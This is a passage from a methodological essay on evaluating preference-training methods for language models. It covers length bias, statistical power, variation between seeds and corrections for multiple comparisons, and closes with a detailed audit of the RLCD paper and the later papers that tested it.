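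The reward is highest when the response is exactly $L$ tokens long, and they set $L$ above the SFT model's average length. The third option was to draw eight responses from the SFT model and keep the longest. The table gives win rates over the SFT model on 500 prompts, judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

| Preference data | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length-only reward | Longest of eight |
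|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labels) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange (votes) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (synthetic pairs) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only policies were trained without preference labels, yet they did about as well as the policies trained on learned rewards. Anyone who compared the learned-reward policies only with SFT would have credited the preference data with the whole gain.

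Length alone didn't decide the judges' preferences, though. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost to ordinary SFT answers, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, which made them more descriptive instead. Without the penalty, the win rate on the RLCD data fell from 64% to 51%.

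"A Long Way to Go" compared the reward scores of SFT and PPO answers of similar length. On WebGPT, only 2% of PPO's gain in reward over SFT remained, compared with 27% on the RLCD data and 53% on Stack Exchange, where the SFT answers were already close to the length limit. Balancing WebGPT's pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

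These models are old, but some newer judges have the same bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found a length bias in three of four judges and none in the fourth, Skywork. Length also sways people, according to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), so human evaluation doesn't remove the problem. It therefore helps to compare a judge's preference for longer answers with people's, as *PRIMEAPE* does for 12 judges.

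Detailed scoring criteria may not remove length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of training with written rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something. Longer responses to the same prompt tended to meet more of those criteria.

#### When the longer answer is better

An answer to the sourdough question that includes a feeding schedule is longer and more useful than "throw it out and start again". Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length can be a legitimate goal, since longer answers may be more informative. A judge that ignored length would still prefer complete answers, which tend to be longer, so a correlation between length and winning doesn't prove bias.

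This complicates length-controlled win rates. The usual approach is to fit a model of the judge's verdicts that includes the difference in length, for example

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(c + d\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, $d$ is the effect of one extra word, and $c$ captures everything else. Setting the lengths equal gives a controlled win rate of $\sigma(c)$. If A's answers are always 100 words longer, its raw win rate is 60% and $d$ is 0.003, then $c$ is $0.405 - 0.3$, or about 0.105, and the controlled win rate is 52.6%. In practice the differences in length must vary between prompts, or the model couldn't separate $c$ from $d$.

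The formula treats the entire effect of length as bias. If the new preference data taught the policy to include steps it used to leave out, and those steps made its answers longer, the correction removes part of a real improvement. Lee and colleagues' correction for summaries has the same weakness. A paper should report raw and length-controlled win rates along with average lengths, and have people read a sample of the longer answers to see whether the extra text is useful.

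A length-only control is more direct. The researcher keeps the same response pairs, marks the longer response in each as preferred, and trains another policy with DPO. If this policy matches the new method, there is no evidence, at least with that judge, that the new labels help beyond favouring length. Taking the longest of n samples from the starting checkpoint takes less compute, but Singhal and colleagues' results show that it can miss gains that training for length produces.

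### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Researchers can avoid judging policies by training a reward model on each dataset and checking which model ranks held-out pairs more accurately. However, the more accurate reward model may not produce the better policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why some of a reward model's mistakes do no harm and others help.

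In their simplified setting, training changes a response's logit (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The rate is $0.01 \times 1.62$, or 0.016, for the excellent answer and $0.2 \times 1.42$, or 0.284, for the mediocre one, about 18 times as fast. The mediocre answer soon takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8, and progress towards the excellent answer almost stops.

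A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would be less accurate but would lead the policy to the excellent answer sooner. Other mistakes hardly matter, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes. If a bad response gets the wrong score but still scores below the policy's average, training will usually make it less likely anyway.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, using three runs for each combination. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true preferences. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the improvement in the trained policy was below 0.4 for every language model, and sometimes negative.

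They also tried an accuracy measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the reward model scores the worse response below the policy's average. It usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlations were still below 0.4. With only 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. The overall finding is more convincing because the results were similar across four language models, and they saw similar trends when a GPT model judged win rates instead.

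Reward-model accuracy can still reveal a failed training run, but a claim about policies needs a comparison of trained policies.

### How many test prompts

Even with an ideal judge, a win rate depends on which prompts are in the test. Score each prompt 1 if the new policy wins and 0 if it loses, and let $p$ be the win rate over all possible prompts. One score has variance

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

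The variance of an average of $n$ independent scores is $1/n$ times as large, so the standard error of the win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test prompts | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| 805 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |

A 55% win rate on 200 prompts is compatible with no difference, while the same result on 805 prompts is good evidence that the judge prefers the new policy. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many prompts. Adding judges for the same prompts is not equivalent to adding prompts, because the judges' verdicts on a prompt are not independent.

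Counting ties as half a win reduces the variance of the per-prompt score by a quarter of the share of ties. With 20% ties and 805 prompts, the standard error at a 50% win rate is 1.6 points instead of 1.8. But ties pull the win rate towards 50%, which makes a real difference harder to see.

An experiment needs more prompts than these margins suggest, because a policy with a true win rate of 55% will often score lower in the test. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, calculate that a one-sided test needs 617 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. A two-sided test, which can also detect that the new policy is worse, needs about 780.

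Many papers instead compare each policy with the same third system. If two policies have win rates of 55% and 52% against that system on 805 prompts, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 2.5 points when the errors are independent. Using the same prompts for both policies usually makes the standard error smaller, so researchers should calculate it from the spread of the per-prompt differences.

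### Variation between training runs

The standard error above applies only to the two finished policies. It leaves out the variation from retraining them with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training data and other random choices. A claim about preference data has to hold across training runs, and adding test prompts can't show that it does. If a policy's true win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for one run is about 2.7 points with 805 prompts and still 2.1 points with 10,000.

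*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026; not the Li of *Preference Leakage*) is one of the larger tests of this variation. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with standard DPO and 19 other preference-training losses, using five seeds for each. All the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and Li measured accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems. Standard DPO scored 49.76% ± 2.27.

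The ±2.27 is a standard deviation between seeds, not a standard error. The best variant, ORPO, scored 53.89% with a standard deviation of 0.60. If both figures are standard deviations over five runs, the 4.12-point difference between the means has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.27^2}{5} + \frac{0.60^2}{5}} \approx 1.05$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.013, the same as the published one.

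If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 2.27 points across runs, the difference between their averages over $k$ runs has a standard error of $2.27\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 3.2 points with one run per method and 1.4 with five. The standard deviation can't be estimated from a single run, so the first row of the table assumes it is exactly 2.27. The second row allows for the uncertainty in estimating it from the five runs.

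| Runs per method | Smallest significant difference | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Five | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |

The study claims that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, the chance is only about 10%.

The standard deviation of 2.27 points is itself uncertain, since five runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.5 points. Li also found that the training software had ignored the seed when shuffling data, so three supposedly different DPO runs in the main comparison all scored exactly 51.18%. After fixing this, Li trained three new DPO runs, which scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%.

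The paper gives the standard deviation of those runs as 0.61 points, which comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. The usual sample estimate divides by two and gives 0.75, which would make the smallest significant difference between single runs 2.1 points rather than 6.3. The paper also states that 12 of the 20 losses produced identical final loss values for all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the non-zero spread in accuracy it reports for each of them. Researchers should first check that changing the seed changes the result, then measure the variation in their own setup.

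These figures are for accuracy on maths problems, and win rates can vary more or less. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the standard deviation of the win rate over three seeds ranged from 0.1 to 38.7 points. The largest value came from Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, a weak reward model, as both labeller and judge. One policy trained with that pairing answered "What does naphthalene do?" by saying that an election hadn't been rigged.

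A paper should report the average over all its runs. Picking the best of five runs would raise the score by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, or 2.6 points if the standard deviation is 2.27 points. If the baseline had only one run, this increase would look like a gain even if the preference data were identical.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who tests enough variants will eventually find one that seems to work. With 19 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/19$, or 0.0026.

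After this correction, none of Li's 19 variants was significantly better than standard DPO. ORPO, with a p-value of 0.013, would have passed an uncorrected test. One variant, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The 19 tests weren't independent, because they all used the same five DPO runs. If those runs happened to score low, every variant would look better than it should. The Bonferroni correction is still valid when tests aren't independent, but it can be stricter than necessary.

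This result doesn't show that the losses are equally good, because with five runs and the corrected threshold, two methods that each vary by 2.27 points must differ by about 6.2 points for the difference to be significant. ORPO's 4-point lead could be real, and a new experiment with more runs of just ORPO and DPO would test this better. The ranking may also change with model size. Among the five methods that train on fixed data in Li's main comparison, SimPO was the worst at 1.5B and the best at 7B.

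The Holm-Bonferroni method protects against false positives as well as plain Bonferroni does and can find more real differences, so there's little reason to prefer the plain version. It divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons for the smallest p-value, by one fewer for the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

When correcting for multiple tests, the team should also count variants it tried but left out of the paper. If a paper makes one main claim, the team can name the comparison for that claim before training, test it without a correction, and treat the other comparisons as exploratory.

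### Why two win rates don't rank a third pair

Suppose policy A beats B on 60% of prompts and beats C on 55%. The table shows how a judge could produce those results while preferring B to C. C's better result against A therefore doesn't establish that C is better than B.

| Share of prompts | Judge's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 35% | A, B, C |
| 25% | C, A, B |
| 20% | B, C, A |
| 20% | B, A, C |

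A beats B in the first two rows, which make up 60% of prompts, and beats C in the first and last, which make up 55%. But B beats C on 75% of prompts, in every row except the second. The judge is perfectly consistent on each prompt and there is no sampling error, so this pattern arises because the policies are good at different things.

Real judges add their own inconsistencies. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) ranked a set of models repeatedly, using a different model as the common opponent each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. The inconsistency was greatest between models of similar ability, as two policies that start from the same checkpoint usually are.

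Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 models on Arena-Hard, using each model in turn as the baseline for the others. The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts give little information about how the others compare. A baseline that nearly always loses is equally uninformative. Models in the middle of the ranking gave results closer to those from comparing every pair directly.

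Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a common opponent when comparing three or fewer models. A paper with one new method and two baselines needs only three direct comparisons. On 805 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, that comes to 4,830 judgements.

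## A worked example: the RLCD comparison

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) tested reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, in which a language model makes its own preference pairs without human labels or a stronger model's help. The paper is worth auditing because its appendices include many useful controls and one of its main baselines may not have worked.

### How RLCD makes a pair

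RLCD turns each prompt into two versions. The positive prompt asks for the quality the researchers want, and the negative prompt asks for its opposite. The model answers both, and the answer to the positive prompt automatically becomes the preferred response.

For the sourdough question, the positive prompt would have "(giving a helpful response)" just before the assistant's answer, and the negative prompt would have "(giving an unhelpful response)" there instead. The first answer might explain how to feed the starter, and the second might say to throw it out. In longer conversations, RLCD also attaches the opposite phrase to the assistant's earlier replies, which makes the contrast stronger. The two prompts should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, so that the responses don't differ in irrelevant ways.

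Yang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why this might give better labels than RLAIF. Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and the labeller's estimate of each response's quality has an independent error of the same size. The labeller then picks the better of two responses to the same prompt 75% of the time. RLCD doesn't depend on the labeller's judgement. If the positive prompt raises average quality by $g$ compared with the negative prompt, the label is correct with probability

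$$\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 98% when $g$ is 3, and it exceeds the labeller's 75% once $g$ is above about 0.95. But a large $g$ also leaves few pairs that are close in quality, so the reward model gets less practice with fine distinctions.

The real labels were much noisier. Yang and colleagues checked them with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. When LLaMA-7B produced the data, the reward model agreed with 68% of RLCD's helpfulness labels and 54% of its harmlessness labels, compared with 56% and 44% for RLAIF.

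### What the comparison kept the same

The paper has three tasks: giving harmless replies in conversations that often contain offensive text, giving helpful replies, and outlining a story from a premise. Each has about 40,000 training prompts. LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B generates the preference data, but the policy always starts from the base LLaMA-7B.

There are three baselines. The first is LLaMA-7B without further training. The second is RLAIF, which Yang and colleagues re-implemented with AlpacaFarm's code because Anthropic had not released its own. The third is context distillation, which runs SFT on the responses to RLCD's positive prompts.

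| Part of the comparison | How the methods compare |
|---|---|
| Training prompts | The same for RLCD, RLAIF and context distillation |
| Model that generates the data | The same within each comparison of trained policies |
| Starting checkpoint | Base LLaMA-7B throughout |
| Instructions | Similar meaning for RLCD and RLAIF; the same positive prompts for RLCD and context distillation |
| Examples in the data-generation and labelling prompts | None in the main experiments |
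| PPO settings | The same search for RLCD and RLAIF |
| SFT settings | AlpacaFarm's defaults for context distillation, with no search |
| Labels | Binary for RLCD, probabilities for RLAIF |

The PPO search covered six strengths of KL penalty and four lengths of training, or 24 combinations. For outlines, Yang and colleagues fixed the length of training and varied only the penalty. For each method, they picked the combination with the highest average reward on 1,000 validation prompts, as scored by that method's own reward model. This gives both methods the same number of trials, but the quality of the selected policy depends on the reward model. If RLAIF's reward model gives higher rewards to harmful responses, the search will favour policies that produce more of them.

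The RLAIF baseline also reproduces only part of Constitutional AI. Yang and colleagues left out the supervised fine-tuning on rewritten answers and applied only the labelling step to a much smaller base model.

After early experiments in which RLCD policies learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", the researchers also removed many mentions of politeness from RLCD's prompts. They considered this fairer to RLAIF, since such openings are an easy way to seem harmless. But it was still a round of prompt tuning for RLCD, while RLAIF's harmlessness instructions came unchanged from Bai and colleagues.

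### Results with data from LLaMA-7B

GPT-4 compared the policies on 1,000 test prompts, and human annotators compared them on 200. Neither helped produce the training data, so preference leakage isn't a concern. The annotators used an eight-point scale, which Yang and colleagues converted so that the two policies' scores add up to 9 and a tie is 4.5. The table gives RLCD's win rate according to GPT-4, with its average human score in brackets.

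| RLCD against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | Helpful replies | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 82.8% (5.44) | 77.0% (5.30) | 90.7% (6.52) | 76.0% (6.02) |
| RLAIF | 84.8% (5.62) | 71.0% (4.64) | 85.4% (5.88) | 78.5% (5.97) |
| Context distillation | 69.7% (4.51) | 67.7% (4.69) | 89.5% (5.73) | 71.8% (5.67) |

With 1,000 prompts, the margins of error on these win rates are 1.8 to 2.9 points, so sampling error can't explain any of GPT-4's preferences for RLCD.

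The human scores are less precise. The paper doesn't report their spread, but if the answers were spread evenly over the eight points, the margin of error would be about 0.32. On that assumption, 4.51, 4.64 and 4.69 are all compatible with a tie. The human scores therefore don't clearly show that RLCD was more harmless than context distillation, although GPT-4 preferred RLCD on almost 70% of prompts.

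These two results can both be right, because a win rate doesn't measure how strong each preference is. If 70% of annotators' answers slightly favoured RLCD, with a score of 5, and the other 30% favoured context distillation more strongly, with an average of 3.3, the average score would be 4.5.

### Did the RLAIF baseline work?

On harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge, RLCD's win rate was two points higher against RLAIF than against untuned LLaMA. That difference is within sampling error, and the two win rates can't establish how RLAIF and LLaMA would compare directly. But a working baseline should normally be harder to beat than an untuned model.

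There is stronger evidence of a problem in RLAIF's reward model. Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,000 pairs with human labels, and it matched the harmlessness labels only 35.6% of the time. The margin of error is about 2 points, so this is far below chance. Reversing all its predictions would have given an accuracy of about 64%, higher than the 52.4% for RLCD's reward model. The same method reached 60.6% on helpfulness, so an accidental swap of all the labels is unlikely.

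Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may pick the worse one because the word "harmful" appears in the question. Some of the instructions also ask for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. They point out that earlier results from Bai and colleagues suggested RLAIF needs examples in the labelling prompt and a model well above 10 billion parameters to label harmlessness better than chance. The baseline used a 7B model with no examples in the prompt.

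But the reward model trained on human preferences gives a different picture when it scores the finished policies:

| Policy | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.26 | −1.01 |
| RLAIF, data from LLaMA-7B | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Context distillation, data from LLaMA-7B | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| RLCD, data from LLaMA-7B | 1.43 | 0.98 |

RLAIF beats LLaMA on both tasks. If the 0.85 gap in harmlessness were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would give RLAIF about a 70% chance of beating LLaMA. The gap between RLCD and RLAIF would give RLCD only a 58% chance, compared with 84.8% in the GPT-4 evaluation.

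These scores also have problems. The human labels behind them came from annotators with different instructions. The reward model gives the 7B version of RLAIF a higher harmlessness score than the 30B version (1.11 vs. 0.98), but Yang and colleagues read samples of both and found the 7B version fairly ineffective and the 30B version reasonable. RLAIF may also have improved on LLaMA in ways that have little to do with preferences, such as ending its answers properly.

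The evidence is more consistent on helpfulness, where the RLAIF baseline probably worked, though not very well. Its reward model was better than chance, its policy scored well above LLaMA, and RLCD's win rate was about 5 points lower against RLAIF than against LLaMA. It's unclear whether the baseline worked on harmlessness, so RLCD's 84.8% win rate there shouldn't count as strong evidence that it beats RLAIF in general. A direct comparison of RLAIF with LLaMA would have helped resolve this, but the paper doesn't include one.

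### Results with data from LLaMA-30B

Using the larger model to generate and label data gives RLAIF a fairer test. The results are much closer:

| RLCD against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | Helpful replies | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 78.9% (5.59) | 78.3% (5.45) | 81.3% (6.42) | 55.7% (5.03) |
| RLAIF | 60.3% (4.71) | 55.3% (4.50) | 47.8% (4.51) | 35.9% (4.76) |
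| Context distillation | 64.5% (4.80) | 69.3% (4.88) | 74.9% (5.72) | 62.2% (5.78) |

GPT-4 preferred RLAIF on outlines by a wide margin. It also slightly preferred RLAIF's helpful replies, but the difference is within the 3-point margin of error, so that result is a tie. It preferred RLCD on harmlessness by more than sampling error can explain.

People didn't share GPT-4's preference for RLAIF's outlines. They gave RLCD's outlines a score of 4.76, but with 200 comparisons, all four human scores against RLAIF are compatible with a tie. GPT-4 agreed with people on only 59% of the outline comparisons, barely distinguishable from chance. According to the abstract, RLCD outperforms RLAIF on all three tasks at both model sizes. At 30B, the evidence supports this only for harmlessness, and only if we trust GPT-4's judgments.

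The larger model's data also seems to have made RLCD worse on two tasks. The share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD to LLaMA fell from 90.7% to 81.3% on helpful replies and from 76.0% to 55.7% on outlines. Human ratings of the outlines also fell by about one point. Yet the accuracy of RLCD's helpfulness labels rose from 68% to 74%. Yang and colleagues used the same contrasting prompts for both models and suggest that larger models may need weaker contrasts. The paper reports no repeated runs, so random variation in training could also explain the declines.

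#### Adding examples to the labelling prompt

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues gave RLAIF's labeller the examples that Bai and colleagues used for harmlessness. With LLaMA-30B, this raised the reward model's agreement with people from 45.7% to 57.0%, about the same as RLCD's 55.9%. The new RLAIF policy beat RLCD in 57.9% of comparisons on harmlessness but 43.1% on helpfulness. Both differences are well outside the margin of error.

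The policy achieved this partly by giving the same empty reply to almost everything. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised and said it wasn't sure how to help. Yang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which dealt only with harmlessness, had weakened the instructions to be helpful.

They call the comparison somewhat unfair to RLCD, whose prompts contained no examples. But someone choosing a method would want to see RLCD compared with the strongest version of RLAIF, and neither version here is clearly the strongest. Examples that covered both qualities might have produced a better baseline than either version.

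### Using the appendices as controls

The other appendix experiments change one part of the comparison at a time. The table gives RLCD's win rate against each version of the baseline, with GPT-4 as the judge and LLaMA-7B as the source of the data.

| Baseline | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | Helpful replies | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RLAIF | 84.8% | 71.0% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
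| RLAIF with binary labels | 85.3% | 72.7% | 87.5% | 71.3% |
| RLAIF with examples for the labeller | 80.2% | 62.9% | – | – |
| RLAIF with responses to the positive prompt | 81.2% | 70.7% | 89.9% | 81.0% |
| RLCD's pairs, relabelled by LLaMA-7B | 86.0% | 75.8% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| RLAIF, with 20% human data for both methods | 68.9% | 59.4% | 55.8% | – |

Differences of less than 3 or 4 points between rows could easily come from the choice of test prompts, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

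Training RLAIF with binary labels cut RLCD's win rate on outlines by about 7 points but made little difference on the other tasks. The original baseline's soft labels may therefore have weakened it on outlines. LLaMA-7B often assigned both responses nearly equal probabilities, which gave the reward model little to learn from.

Generating both of RLAIF's responses with the positive prompt didn't consistently improve its results, so better prompts alone don't explain RLCD's lead at 7B. However, this version still relied on LLaMA-7B's poor labels, which could have hidden any benefit from better responses. The same test with LLaMA-30B would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

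The relabelling test keeps RLCD's responses but replaces its labels with the model's own judgements. With LLaMA-7B, this removed any sign of an advantage over ordinary RLAIF, so RLCD's success depended on labelling responses by the prompts that produced them. The model could write two contrasting responses but couldn't reliably tell which was better. With LLaMA-30B, RLCD beat the relabelled version by only 54.6% to 45.4% on harmlessness. It tied on helpful replies and lost on outlines, where it won 36.4% of comparisons, so a capable labeller made the automatic labels unnecessary on those two tasks.

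These tests fill three cells of the two-by-two design. The fourth would need ordinary pairs labelled by prompt, which is impossible because both responses come from the same prompt. The paper also doesn't compare RLAIF directly with the relabelled version, so we can only estimate the effect of RLCD's responses indirectly.

Mixing in human data reduced RLCD's lead over RLAIF on helpful replies from 35 points above a tie to about 6. This suggests that much of the original gap came from RLAIF's bad labels, which a modest amount of human data could partly correct. But the experiment didn't include a policy trained on the human data alone, so it can't show whether either method's synthetic pairs added anything.

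#### Longer answers

With data from LLaMA-7B, RLCD's helpful replies averaged 118 tokens, more than three times as long as RLAIF's. LLaMA's averaged 79 tokens and context distillation's averaged 34. RLCD's outlines were also more than twice as long as RLAIF's. Yang and colleagues argue that longer answers may meet the criteria better, which is plausible for outlines and requests for advice. But they report no length-controlled win rates, so we can't tell how much of RLCD's lead came from length.

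Length is a concern because Singhal and colleagues' length-only policy matched one trained on RLCD's helpfulness data. The preferred response was longer in 63.1% of RLCD's pairs. Removing pairs until neither longer nor shorter responses had an advantage reduced the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62. The resulting policy lost to the ordinary one, winning 44% of comparisons.

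Length can't explain every result. When LLaMA-30B generated the preference data, RLCD's outlines averaged 139 tokens and RLAIF's averaged 89, but GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's. With the same data source, the two methods' harmlessness replies were similar in length, and GPT-4 preferred RLCD's.

The 7B harmlessness results have a different weakness. RLCD's policy often refused in similar words, so only 42.5% of the two-word phrases in a sample of its replies were distinct, compared with 77.2% for RLAIF. Yang and colleagues note that many of these refusals were correct. But in an experiment whose prompts asked only for harmlessness, RLCD often gave irrelevant replies, and GPT-4 still preferred it to every baseline on harmlessness.

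### Missing comparisons

The paper never tests LLaMA with the positive prompt at inference. That test would need no training and would show whether RLCD does more than adding a few words to the prompt. Context distillation is a partial substitute because it trains a model to imitate the prompted one. RLCD clearly beat it on helpful replies and outlines, so it would probably beat the prompted model on those tasks too. The missing test matters more for harmlessness, where people saw no difference between RLCD and context distillation at 7B.

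A simple prompt might have made LLaMA a stronger baseline on outlines. Its outlines averaged 159 tokens, mainly because some were badly formatted and ran on to the 300-token limit. Part of RLCD's win over LLaMA on this task may therefore come only from ending its outlines at the right point.

The comparison also lacks a best-of-n baseline. Yang and colleagues could have sampled 16 answers from LLaMA-7B and used RLCD's reward model to pick one. This would be especially useful on harmlessness, where the reward model barely beat chance on human-labelled pairs, but training against it still produced a policy that GPT-4 strongly preferred to LLaMA. If best-of-16 did no better than one random sample, the policy's improvement probably came from something other than a good ranking of LLaMA's responses.

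Yang and colleagues could fairly easily have added an RLHF baseline, a policy trained only on human labels. The harmlessness and helpfulness prompts came with human preferences, and they had already trained a reward model on those preferences for evaluation. They could have run PPO with that reward model, although they would then have needed another one to score the policies. Without this baseline, the paper can't show how close RLCD comes to RLHF.

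The paper doesn't report repeated training runs either. This matters little for a 35-point lead, unless one of the runs collapsed. But a second run could change the winner in several of the 30B comparisons, where the differences are only a few points.

The evidence supports the narrow claim that, when LLaMA-7B had to generate its own preference data without examples or human labels, labelling responses by prompt produced better policies than asking the model to compare them. RLCD also produced more helpful replies and better outlines than SFT on the positive responses. The results don't show that people judge RLCD's policies to be more harmless than those from context distillation, that RLCD beats a competent RLAIF baseline, or that it can replace human labels.

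### Later papers that tested RLCD

*PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most similar comparison. It used Yi-34B-Chat to generate preference data and DPO to train Yi-6B-Chat, so both models could already follow instructions. The paper's method, also called PopAlign, combines RLCD's contrasting prompts with five other ways of making one response better than another, such as using a larger model or asking for a revision.

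GPT models judged the results. The first two columns below give each policy's win rate against PopAlign, so 50 is a tie. The third gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last gives scores on Arena-Hard.

| Training for Yi-6B-Chat | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 36.0 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| RLAIF | 49.5 | 34.5 | 11.7 | 4.5 |
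| Context distillation | 43.4 | 31.9 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| RLCD | 35.9 | 47.2 | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| DPO on the original UltraFeedback labels | 50.9 | 50.2 | 15.8 | 5.7 |
| PopAlign | 50.0 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 5.5 |

RLCD's advantage in helpfulness carried over to the newer models, but its advantage in harmlessness did not. It did worse on harmlessness than RLAIF, context distillation and the untouched model. These comparisons are indirect, because every policy was evaluated against PopAlign rather than the other baselines. Still, the 12.5-point gap between RLCD and the untouched model is a reason not to rely on the 2023 harmlessness result.

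It's unclear what caused the reversal. Yi-6B-Chat had already had some safety training, so there may have been little left to gain. The cause could also be the training prompts, which came from UltraFeedback instead of Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, or Wang and colleagues' use of the same training settings for every method. RLAIF also barely changed Yi-6B-Chat's scores on the first three measures, so beating RLAIF on helpfulness is again weak evidence.

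PopAlign's own lead over RLCD needs a control too. PopAlign makes six pairs for each prompt, while RLCD makes one, so some of the lead could come from extra data. Some may also come from differences in the labels. In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 75.5% of the labels from RLCD-style prompts and 91.5% of those from a version that made the model first think about how to write a good or bad answer. A separate reward model agreed with only 56.5% of the RLCD-style labels, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance.

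#### Reward models trained on RLCD's data

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, describe RLCD's main trade-off as fewer wrong labels in exchange for less natural responses. They compare how often a pair of responses appears in RLCD's data with how often it would appear if the model answered the original prompt twice. The ratio is

$$\frac{P(y_1 \mid x, +)\,P(y_2 \mid x, -)}{P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x)}$$

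where $+$ and $-$ stand for the positive and negative prompts. If the positive prompt makes the first response five times as likely and the negative prompt makes the second four times as likely, the pair appears 20 times as often as it normally would. The reward model then spends much of its training on responses that the policy may seldom write.

RMBoost instead generates one response normally, then creates the second by having the model improve or damage the first in specified ways. Shen and colleagues report that it produces more accurate reward models and higher policy win rates than other synthetic methods do on three datasets. Only one of the two responses comes from an altered prompt, so the pairs should usually stay closer to what the model normally writes.

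Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, also found RLCD weaker than their own method. They sample 64 responses from the policy's starting checkpoint and pair the two that a reward model trained on human labels scores highest and lowest. On Anthropic's dialogue data, they compared these pairs with RLCD's published pairs, mixing human data into both training sets.

Pace and colleagues attribute RLCD's weaker results to responses that differ from those the policy writes during training. But their test made this mismatch worse than it was in the original 7B experiment, because RLCD's published pairs came from LLaMA and they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Their own method used that T5 model's responses, which may explain part of its advantage. Generating new RLCD pairs with the same T5 model would have tested this, provided the model could follow the contrasting prompts.

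Another follow-up kept RLCD's contrasting prompts but didn't assume that the positive prompt always produces the better response. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the model may misunderstand the instruction or draw a bad sample. It therefore uses the prompts a second time to have the model score its own responses, and then trains with DPO. The scoring brings back the judging step that RLCD had removed, so relabelled RLCD pairs would be a natural baseline.
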